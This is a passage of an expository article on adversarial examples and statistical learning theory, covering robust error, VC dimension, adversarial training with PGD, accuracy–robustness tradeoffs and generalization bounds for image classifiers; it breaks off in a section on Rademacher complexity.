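# Adversarial Examples and Statistical Learning Theory: VC Dimension, No-Free-Lunch Results and the Limits of Robustness

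## Adversarial examples and the basic terms of learning theory

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are altered photographs that an image classifier mislabels although a person can see no difference. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data a learning algorithm needs before good results on its training examples carry over to new ones. Its classical results concern new inputs that arrive at random, whereas an attacker searches for an input on which the model fails. Much of the theory in this area is about which classical results still hold when the model is tested on the worst nearby input.

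### A small change to a photograph

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard image collection for measuring robustness, consists of pictures 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, which makes D = 3,072 numbers per picture. Each number runs from 0 to 255. The classifier has to choose among ten labels, such as frog, ship and truck. Suppose an attacker starts with a picture of a frog that the classifier gets right and can change each of the 3,072 numbers by at most 8, so that a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The result still looks like the same frog. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, so they write this limit as r = 8/255.

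*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with exactly this budget. A network with ordinary training is listed there with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered test pictures and 0.0% under attack. For practically every picture that the network classified correctly, a search within the budget found a version that it misclassified. Special training helps a good deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 defended models from the leaderboard, and the most robust of them withstands attack on 75.28% of test pictures and classifies 93.6% of unaltered ones correctly.

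In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed how small input changes can have a large effect in the simplest case, a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker pushes every number by r in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up and the total moves by r × D × m, where m is the average size of a weight. With the CIFAR-10 figures, that is about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and moves the total by about 1.7m, if the weights are of similar size. Deep networks are not linear, and how much of their weakness this account explains is a separate question.

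Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". They also compared their changes with random noise on handwritten digits. A network was still right about half the time when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered inputs also fooled other networks trained on different data, so one unlucky training run could not explain the effect.

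*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) points out that Biggio and colleagues independently observed the same thing. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Biggio and Roli, traces the wider field further back, to 2004, when researchers first worked out attacks on linear spam filters.

### Standard error and robust error

Let P be the unknown distribution from which labelled inputs (x, y) come, and let h be a classifier. The standard error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, unaltered input:

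err(h) = Pr [ h(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The perturbation set U(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker may choose. For the image budget above it is

U(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every coordinate i }.

Other choices suit other threats. The attacker might flip a few bits of a binary record, or put stickers on a traffic sign. In Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, the only condition on U(x) is that it must not be empty. The robust error of h is then

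R(h) = Pr [ h(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in U(x) ], with (x, y) drawn from P,

and robust accuracy is 1 − R(h). Chance picks x, and the attacker, who knows the classifier completely, picks x′. One bad x′ among billions of harmless ones is enough to count x as an error. If U(x) contains x itself, robust error can never be smaller than standard error, and if U(x) contains nothing else the two coincide.

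Nobody can compute R(h) exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case, as far as anyone knows) even for networks with a single layer. Experimenters instead run attacks, but a failed attack doesn't prove that an input is safe, since a better attack might have succeeded. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure unless it comes with a proof. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that no allowed alteration works, is a lower bound and often falls far below the true figure.

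### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The formula for robust error compares the classifier's output at x′ with the label of the original x. Other authors compare it with something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions. Let c be the true function, which gives every input its correct label. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example

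- under the prediction-change definition, if h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- under the constant-in-the-ball definition, if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so that the original's label is the right answer throughout U(x);
- under the exact-in-the-ball definition, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the right answer is whatever the true function gives at the altered point.

The last two names come from Gourdeau and colleagues. The definitions can give different results even when the input is just a position on a ruler. Suppose the true label is red to the left of 0 and blue to the right, and the attacker can move a point by up to 1. Suppose first that the classifier has learned the wrong boundary and switches from red to blue at 2.

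| Classifier's boundary | Original point | Prediction change | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 (the truth) | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |

The attacker can move the point from −0.5 to 0.3. The classifier still labels it red, but the true label at 0.3 is blue, so this is a mistake only under the exact-in-the-ball definition. In the bottom row, the moved point is an adversarial example under two of the definitions even though the classifier is perfect, because the attacker has moved it across the true boundary and the classifier has correctly changed its label.

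Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case of this. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer. If an attacker may flip one bit, the true parity function has a constant-in-the-ball error of 100% when measured against itself, but its exact-in-the-ball error is zero, as it is for any classifier that matches the true function.

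The gap can also go the other way. Diochnos and colleagues studied conjunctions, functions that output 1 only when every bit on some list is 1, on uniformly random bit strings. Suppose the learned list has 100 bits and the true list has 5. Changing the classifier's output then takes about 50 flips on average, but at most 6 flips are needed to turn any string into one that the classifier gets wrong. A classic algorithm for learning conjunctions often produces a list much longer than the true one, so such cases are not unusual.

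All three definitions agree when the classifier is right on x and the true label is constant on U(x). The condition on the true label is reasonable for photographs and small budgets, and the RobustBench budgets follow a convention meant to satisfy it. Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition on principle. It is harder to use in practice because it requires the true label at points nobody has labelled, while the constant-in-the-ball definition requires only the label of x. Benchmarks and most learning theorems use the constant-in-the-ball definition, and unqualified "robust error" refers to it.

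### Learning from a sample

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, trace it to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and by Valiant in 1984. A learner receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from P, and outputs a classifier. This classifier is compared with those in a fixed class H, such as all neural networks of a given architecture. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples (the "probably"), its classifier's error exceeds that of the best classifier in H by at most ε (the "approximately").

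The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices for learning. This number must suffice for every distribution P, because P is unknown. Such a guarantee is called distribution-free, and the least favourable distribution determines how many examples it requires. The realizable case assumes that some classifier in H has zero error. The agnostic case drops this assumption, so even the best classifier in H may make many mistakes.

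The obvious method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. This works if training error is close to true error. For one classifier fixed in advance, the gap between the two shrinks like 1/√n. But ERM uses the training data to choose its classifier, so its gap can be much larger. For example, given a million classifiers that guess at random and 20 training examples, there is a better than even chance that at least one classifier gets all 20 right, and ERM would pick it.

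Uniform convergence rules this out. It means that, with high probability, training error and true error lie within ε of each other for all classifiers in H at once. Let ĥ be the choice of ERM and g the best classifier in H, and write train(h) for the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Then

err(ĥ) ≤ train(ĥ) + ε ≤ train(g) + ε ≤ err(g) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest training error in the class. The outer steps follow from uniform convergence, applied once to ĥ and once to g.

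### VC dimension and the classical rates

Whether uniform convergence holds depends on how many different ways the class H can label a finite set of points. The number of classifiers in H is not a useful measure, since most interesting classes are infinite. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible assignment of two labels to those points. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

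For example, each half-space classifier in the plane is a straight line, with the label + on one side and − on the other. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labeled in eight ways. In two of these, all the labels agree, and a line that passes to one side of the triangle produces them. In the other six, one corner has a different label from the other two, and a line can separate that corner from the others. So half-spaces shatter these three points, and d is at least 3.

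Half-planes cannot produce every possible labelling of four points, wherever the points are placed. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others (or on its edge), we can label it − and the rest +. Any half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle, including the point that should be outside. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, we can label the ends of one diagonal + and the ends of the other −. The diagonals cross, and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line at once. Hence d = 3. In D dimensions the same kind of argument gives d = D + 1, which is also the number of adjustable parameters, D weights and an offset. The VC dimension does not match the number of parameters in general, since the classifiers that output the sign of sin(ax) have a single parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension.

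By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label n ≥ d points in at most (en/d)^d ways, where e ≈ 2.718. Without a limit on d, the number could be 2^n. For half-planes and 100 points, the sharper sum behind the lemma's bound allows at most 166,751 of the more than 10^30 possible labelings. An infinite class with finite VC dimension therefore behaves like a finite and fairly small one on any given sample, and the fluke in the guessing example becomes unlikely once n is large compared with d.

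The classical sample complexities are, up to constant factors,

- (d + log(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable case, or about d/ε;
- (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic case, or about d/ε².

Matching lower bounds show that no learner can do better in general, and ERM comes within a logarithmic factor of both. The extra 1/ε in the agnostic case comes from sampling noise. If some classifier is perfect, the learner can discard a rival after one mistake, and a rival with error ε will make one within about 1/ε examples. When every classifier makes mistakes, the learner must distinguish two error rates that differ by ε, and the 1/√n noise drops below ε only when n reaches about 1/ε². A class of infinite VC dimension has no finite sample complexity. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns learners that face every possible target function.

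Half-spaces on raw CIFAR-10 pixels have VC dimension d = 3,073. For ε = 0.01, the rates come to roughly 300,000 examples in the realizable case and 31 million in the agnostic case, ignoring constants. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the guarantee does not apply. Learning from these images may still succeed, because the rates are for the worst-case distribution.

### Robust training, ideal and actual

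The robust counterpart of ERM follows directly. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) picks the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training set, that is, the h that minimizes

(1/n) × the number of training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) for which some x′ in U(xᵢ) has h(x′) ≠ yᵢ.

For neural networks nobody can carry this out exactly. Adversarial training is the practical approximation, and its usual form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced the count of errors with a smooth loss L and looked for network parameters θ that solve

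minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over x′ in U(x) ].

The inner maximization is an attack on the current network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in U(x), shifts every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into U(x) if it falls outside, and repeats. An ordinary training step then updates the network on the altered images, and the cycle repeats with new attacks on the updated network.

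On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 within the budget of 8. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, so part of the apparent robustness disappeared when the attack ran longer. RobustBench, which uses a stronger mix of attacks, lists a network trained by this method at 44.04%.

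The quality of the inner search also matters in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on examples from a one-step attack, and on handwritten digits this cut the error under that same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large budgets, networks trained this way had no robustness against PGD, because the networks had adapted only to the narrow set of alterations that one step produces. Hanneke and Shaeiri call RERM the formalization of adversarial training. Theorems about RERM do bear on practice, but they describe a learner with a perfect attack and a perfect optimizer.

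ERM and RERM are proper learners because they always return a member of H. An improper learner may return a classifier outside H, though its error is still compared with the best error achievable in H. A typical improper learner takes a majority vote, for example among three half-plane classifiers trained on different parts of the data. The boundary of the combined classifier can have corners, so the combined classifier is generally not a half-plane. The number of voters needed depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. For standard error, learnability never requires an improper learner, because ERM already learns every class of finite VC dimension.

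## What a bound on test error leaves open

PAC learning guarantees bound a classifier's standard error, which is the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn from the data distribution. The inputs it misclassifies form its error set. For an attacker who searches near an ordinary input, the distance from that input to the error set matters more than the set's probability.

### Small error sets that are close to everything

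Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1 and the correct label is red everywhere. A classifier wrongly answers blue on a hundred slivers, each a millionth wide, one in the middle of every hundredth of the line. Its standard error is 1 in 10,000. Every point lies within 0.005 of a sliver, so an attacker who can move inputs by r = 0.005 always succeeds, and the robust error is 100%. If the blue region were instead a single block from 0 to 0.0001, the standard error would be the same but the robust error would be only 0.51%. Even someone who knew the standard error exactly could not use it to tell these two cases apart.

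Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, describes this in terms of sets. Let E be the error set and E_r the set of all points within distance r of E. The standard error is the probability of E, and the robust error is the probability of E_r as long as the true label does not change within distance r. A PAC guarantee puts an upper limit on the probability of E but not on that of E_r. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, likewise note that adversarial examples are consistent with good generalization if their total probability is small. The slivers are artificial, but in high dimensions even an error set in one piece can lie close to most inputs, because of an effect called concentration of measure.

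### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

One might hope that the most accurate classifier would also be robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task where the opposite is true. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With concrete numbers filled in, each input has 10,001 features:

- the first equals y with probability 0.7 and −y with probability 0.3;
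- each of the other 10,000 comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.05y and standard deviation 1.

The sign of a single weak feature agrees with the label only 52% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.05y and standard deviation 0.01, so its mean is five standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average errs about 3 times in 10 million.

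If the attacker can change every feature by up to r, the best attack on the averaging classifier moves each weak feature by r towards the wrong label.

| Allowed change r | Typical average, in standard deviations towards the correct side | Accuracy of averaging | Accuracy of the first feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.99997% | 70% |
| 0.02 | 3 | 99.87% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 50% | 70% |
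| 0.08 | −3 | 0.13% | 70% |
| 0.1 | −5 | 0.00003% | 70% |

At r = 0.1, the attacker turns an almost perfect classifier into one that is almost always wrong, though each change is a tenth of the feature's noise. The first feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.1 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 70% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this task, for r of at least 0.1, any classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 7δ/3. (Here δ is an error rate, not the failure probability from the PAC definition.) A standard accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to about 2.3%, and 90% limits it to about 23%. More generally, if the first feature agrees with the label with probability q, the bound is δq/(1 − q), which is 19δ for their example of q = 0.95.

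The proof rests on the fact that an attack with r = 0.1 makes the weak features look exactly like those of an unaltered input from the other class. Let a be the probability that the classifier goes against the weak features when the first feature agrees with them, and b the same probability when the first feature disagrees with them. On unaltered inputs the weak features point to the true label, and the first feature agrees with them 70% of the time, so

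δ = 0.7a + 0.3b.

After the attack the weak features point to the wrong label, and the classifier is right only if it goes against them. The first feature now disagrees with them 70% of the time, so robust accuracy is at most

0.3a + 0.7b ≤ (7/3) × (0.7a + 0.3b) = 7δ/3.

The classifier that uses only the first feature has a = 0 and b = 1. Its standard error is 30% and its robust accuracy is 70%, so it meets the bound exactly.

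More data would not help, because the conflict lies in the distribution. Even with complete knowledge of the distribution, the best possible classifier gives the first feature very little weight and lowers the error only from 2.9 to 2.6 in 10 million. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a support vector machine (a standard method for fitting a linear classifier) that minimizes its ordinary loss over the whole distribution has over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. If it minimizes the loss under attack instead, it discards the weak features, and its standard and robust accuracy are both 70%. So a learner can meet every requirement of PAC theory and still return a vulnerable classifier.

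It is less clear how far this carries over to photographs. In the example, someone who knew the distribution would confidently assign the altered input to the other class. The averaging classifier therefore makes almost no mistakes under the exact-in-the-ball definition, if the more probable label is taken as the truth. The theorem depends on the constant-in-the-ball definition, which treats the original label as correct even after the input is altered. People still see a frog in an altered photograph of a frog, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

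Their measurements do show that adversarial training can lower standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training classified 92.20% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.00% under attack at r = 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.93% and lowered standard accuracy to 79.57%. At r = 2/255 the loss in standard accuracy was under three points, and on handwritten digits at r = 0.1 there was none. With few training examples, adversarial training improved standard accuracy on the digits, but this benefit disappeared as the training set grew. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. On their fitted curve, the largest change an attack must make to any pixel falls to about a third as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

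These losses of accuracy are compatible with the theorem, but they don't establish that its conflict between accuracy and robustness exists in real images, since imperfect training could also produce them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) attributes them to the training methods, on the grounds that the classes in real image collections are well separated. The size of the loss has changed. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey is more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures than the undefended network of 2018 was.

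### How many small changes add up

The averaging classifier is linear, and it illustrates the explanation given by Goodfellow and colleagues. Every weak feature has a weight of 1/10,000. When the attacker moves all of them by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 0.1, or ten standard deviations. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only 0.001, a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift the attacker causes, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of features.

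For any linear classifier, let s be the score and wᵢ the weights. The prediction withstands every change of size r exactly when

y × s > r × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|).

In both classifiers from the example, the weights add up to 1, so the score must exceed 0.1 on the correct side to withstand the attack. The average of the weak features is typically only 0.05, while the first feature gives a score of 1 whenever it is right. Both classifiers are linear, but the one that averages the weak features is vulnerable because it spreads its weight over many features that each carry less signal than the attacker can remove.

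Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% at r = 0.25. To attack deep networks they used the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear around the input and moves every pixel by r in the direction that raises the loss. The method usually fooled the networks, and they argued that deep networks behave almost linearly because designers choose components that make training easy. The most common of these, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

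The linear account competed with a view closer to the slivers, in which adversarial examples are improbable pockets scattered among natural inputs like rational numbers among the reals. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) attributes this view to Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that once an input has moved far enough in the right direction, the wrong label persists over a long stretch. They also suggested that one altered picture fools several networks because the networks have learned similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a strongly non-linear classifier.

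Later measurements contradict the assumption that a network is linear around each input. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from a picture to its altered version crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does. A weaker version of the linear account is still possible, since small effects can add up even if the network's output bends many times along the path. But linearity doesn't explain why a network would rely on weak features at all. The example of Tsipras and colleagues gives a reason, that weak features improve standard accuracy.

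### Guarantees that are empty for large networks

The discussion so far assumed that the standard error was known to be small, but classical theory usually cannot establish even that for large neural networks. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with p parameters and L layers lies between constant multiples of pL log(p/L) and pL log p. Their lower bound uses networks that store the desired labels in the binary digits of their weights and read out a few digits at a time in later layers, which is why depth multiplies the capacity.

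ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 50 layers and about 25.6 million parameters. With constants ignored, both expressions then come to more than 20 billion. A much more cautious assumption is d = p, since Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, describe the parameter count as a typical lower limit for the VC dimension. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives the VC bound in the form

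err(h) ≤ train(h) + C × √(d log n / n),

where C is a constant. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and C = 1, the last term is about 74, so the theorem guarantees an error of no more than 7,400%. Such a bound is called vacuous. The term would fall below 1 only with some 500 million images.

A sharper constant would not make the bound useful, as an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) shows. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test pictures, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and between 86% and 89% on test pictures. A distribution-free bound for all networks of this architecture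 has to cover the random labels too, so it must allow a gap of 90 points between training and test error even when the labels are real. Memorizing labels does not take a very large network. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + D parameters that fits any labelling of n inputs, which for CIFAR-10 means 103,072 parameters.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, extend this criticism of the VC bound to every bound that ignores both the data and the training algorithm, because the VC bound is already the best of that type. They add that larger networks have a larger VC dimension, and therefore a higher bound, but tend to have lower test error. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) still describes VC bounds as typically vacuous for modern networks.

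### Newer bounds on average error

A bound can be much tighter if it depends on the classifier that training found. Dziugaite and Roy used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to networks drawn at random from a probability distribution instead of to a single network. They fixed one distribution over the weights before seeing the data. After training, they looked for a second distribution, around the trained weights, whose networks still classified well. The guaranteed error is the average training error of networks drawn from the second distribution, plus a penalty that grows with its divergence from the first. For a two-label version of the handwritten digits, they guaranteed an error of at most 16–22%, while held-out data gave an upper limit of about 3%.

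Other bounds depend on description length. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a classifier that a program of K bits can reproduce, trained on n examples, has a gap between training and true error of at most about √(0.35K/n). The number of parameters does not matter if the trained network compresses well enough. With 50,000 examples, however, the bound guarantees a gap below one half only if the program is shorter than about 4.5 kilobytes, whereas the uncompressed weights of ResNet-50 take up about 100 megabytes.

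The tightest recent results come from Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. The network's last hidden layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple rule labels a held-out picture by a vote among the training pictures with the most similar lists. The bound then adds up

- how often this vote is wrong on the held-out part;
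- how often the vote and the network disagree there;
- how often the network disagrees, on further unlabelled pictures, with the final network trained on all the data.

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and allowances for sampling error bring the total to 12.4%. The measured test error is 4.3%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) had reached 17.36% with a smaller network and a related method.

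| Source | Task | Measured error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.36% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (100 labels), ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, vote on features learned from other data | 0.9% | 1.4% |

This progress comes partly from a change of method. Göring and colleagues describe their proof as closer to testing on held-out data than to capacity measures such as the VC dimension. Non-vacuous bounds now also exist for language models. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports an upper bound of 13.60 bits on the loss of Gemma-2B, compared with a measured loss of 6.43 bits and 17.97 bits for random guessing.

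All these results concern inputs drawn at random. Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a standard error of 7.8% but no robust accuracy at r = 8/255, so even a tight bound of 7.8% on standard error would have been compatible with total failure under attack. Göring and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover robustness. Their three rates are all measured on unaltered pictures, so an attack that moves a picture's features in among those of another class changes none of the rates. A similar held-out argument would work for robust error if one counted every held-out picture that some allowed alteration would cause the network to misclassify. This requires proving, for each picture that seems safe, that no allowed alteration would do so.

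## Generalization bounds for the robust loss

The most direct way to extend learning theory to attacks is to keep the classical arguments and change only the loss. The ordinary loss of a classifier on an example is 1 if it mislabels the input and 0 otherwise. The robust loss is 1 if it mislabels at least one altered version of the input in U(x), and 0 otherwise. The average of the robust loss over P is the robust error, and RERM minimizes its average over the training examples. If these two averages lie within ε of each other for every classifier in H, the three-step argument for ERM works unchanged, and RERM returns a classifier whose robust error is within 2ε of the best in H. The number of examples needed to bring the averages this close depends on the capacity of the class of robust losses, which can be very different from the capacity of H.

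### The adversarial VC dimension

In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) measured this capacity by replacing each classifier h with a corrupted version. The corrupted classifier outputs + at x if h gives + on all of U(x), − if h gives − on all of U(x), and otherwise a third symbol that counts as wrong whatever the true label is. Its ordinary error equals the robust error of h, so standard proof techniques apply.

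The adversarial VC dimension, written A here, is the largest number n of labelled examples on which the classifiers in H can produce all 2^n patterns of robust success and failure. If U(x) contains only x, then A = d. Cullina and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, RERM needs at most

(A log(A/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples in the agnostic case. This is the classical rate with A in place of d, apart from a logarithmic factor that a finer argument can remove.

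Cullina and colleagues showed that A = D + 1 for half-spaces, the same as the ordinary VC dimension, if the attacker can move inputs by up to r in any of the usual distance measures. To see why, we can scale each half-space so that its score at x, multiplied by the true label, is the distance from x to the boundary, negative if x is on the wrong side. The classifier withstands the attack when this signed distance exceeds r. For n fixed examples, the signed distances (z₁, …, zₙ) depend linearly on the D weights and the offset, so all possible lists of distances lie in a subspace of at most D + 1 dimensions.

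If n is larger than D + 1, there is a non-zero vector (v₁, …, vₙ) perpendicular to that subspace, and we can choose its sign so that the sum of the vᵢ is at least zero. If some half-space succeeded exactly on the examples with vᵢ > 0, then zᵢ − r would be positive wherever vᵢ is positive and at most zero elsewhere, so the sum of vᵢ(zᵢ − r) would be positive. But the sum of vᵢzᵢ is zero, so the sum of vᵢ(zᵢ − r) equals −r times the sum of the vᵢ, which is at most zero. So no half-space produces this pattern.

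Half-spaces on CIFAR-10 pixels therefore keep their capacity of 3,073, and the rough figure of 31 million examples for ε = 0.01 still applies. The capacity can even fall if an attacker can change one coordinate without limit, since that coordinate becomes useless and A drops to D. The theorem compares RERM with the best half-space under attack, which may itself be poor, so these results do not show that half-spaces are robust.

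### When the attacker enlarges the class

For any D, Cullina and colleagues also found a class with d = 1 whose adversarial VC dimension is at least D. The inputs are the points with whole-number coordinates in D dimensions, and each classifier labels a single point + and everything else −. No classifier labels two points +, so d = 1. The attacker can change every coordinate by up to 1.

The two-dimensional inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both have the true label −. A classifier that labels only one point + fails on an input if the attacker can move that input to the + point.

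| The classifier's + point | Withstands attack at (−1, 1) | Withstands attack at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | no |
| (1, 0) | yes | no |
| (0, 1) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | yes | yes |

All four patterns occur, so A is at least 2. In D dimensions, take D inputs, where the i-th has −1 in position i and 1 everywhere else. A classifier whose + point consists of zeros and ones withstands attack on the i-th input exactly when that point's i-th coordinate is 1. The 2^D such classifiers produce all 2^D patterns.

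This can cause RERM to fail. Let D = 200, let each of the 200 special inputs be equally likely, and give the learner 100 examples. RERM may choose the + point with ones in the positions of the training inputs and zeros elsewhere. The resulting classifier has zero robust training error, but it fails under attack on every special input outside the training sample, so its robust error is at least 50%. Its standard error is zero because none of the special inputs is the + point. The + point with ones everywhere gives a classifier with zero robust error, but both classifiers have zero robust training error, so minimizing that error does not favor either one.

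More data improves the bound for a fixed D, but a larger D can cancel the gain. If we place the grids of all dimensions side by side in one input space, the class still has d = 1 but A is infinite, so the bound is vacuous at every sample size. The problem in the example is still learnable, because a learner that always put its + point far from the training inputs would do perfectly. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, built a harder class with VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner fails, although improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension.

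### Perturbation sets with at most k elements

An attacker with a limited number of options can enlarge a class only so much. Suppose U(x) never has more than k elements. The allowed versions of n training inputs then make up at most nk points, and by Sauer's lemma H can label these in at most (enk/d)^d ways. The labels on these points determine which examples count as robust failures, so there are no more than (enk/d)^d patterns of success and failure. To produce all 2^n patterns, n can be at most

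d × log₂(enk/d),

which limits A to the order of d log k.

In the realizable case, this gives a sample complexity of order d log k / ε, up to further logarithmic factors. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) credits the result to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour's *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022). Their 2018 analysis had a factor of k log k, according to Montasser's 2023 thesis. With the log k factor, doubling the attacker's options adds only about d/ε examples.

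Small discrete attacks increase the bound moderately. An attacker who can flip up to two bits of a 100-bit record has k = 5,051 options, so log k is about 8.5. For pictures, the increase is enormous. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values within the budget of 8, so k can reach 17^3072 and log k can reach about 8,700. If inputs are real numbers instead of stored integers, k is infinite.

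The bound can also be very loose. For half-spaces on CIFAR-10, it limits A to about 39 million, while the exact value is 3,073. But A itself can grow with k. In the grid example, k = 3^D and A is at least D, so A grows in proportion to log k. Montasser's thesis shows that for some classes no proper learner can avoid a factor of log k, while improper learners can avoid any dependence on k.

### Rademacher complexity and the input dimension

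The VC dimension of a network grows with its number of parameters. Rademacher complexity depends instead on the size of the weights and on the actual training data, and it measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Take n training examples z₁, …, zₙ and give each an independent random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class F is

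Rad(F) = the average over the signs of [ the maximum over f in F of (1/n) × (σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)) ].

The complexity is zero if F contains only one function, because the signs cancel on average. It reaches its largest value, 1/2, if F contains losses with every possible pattern of zeros and ones, because some loss in F is then one wherever the sign is positive and zero elsewhere. A network that can memorize random labels has a complexity at or near 1/2.

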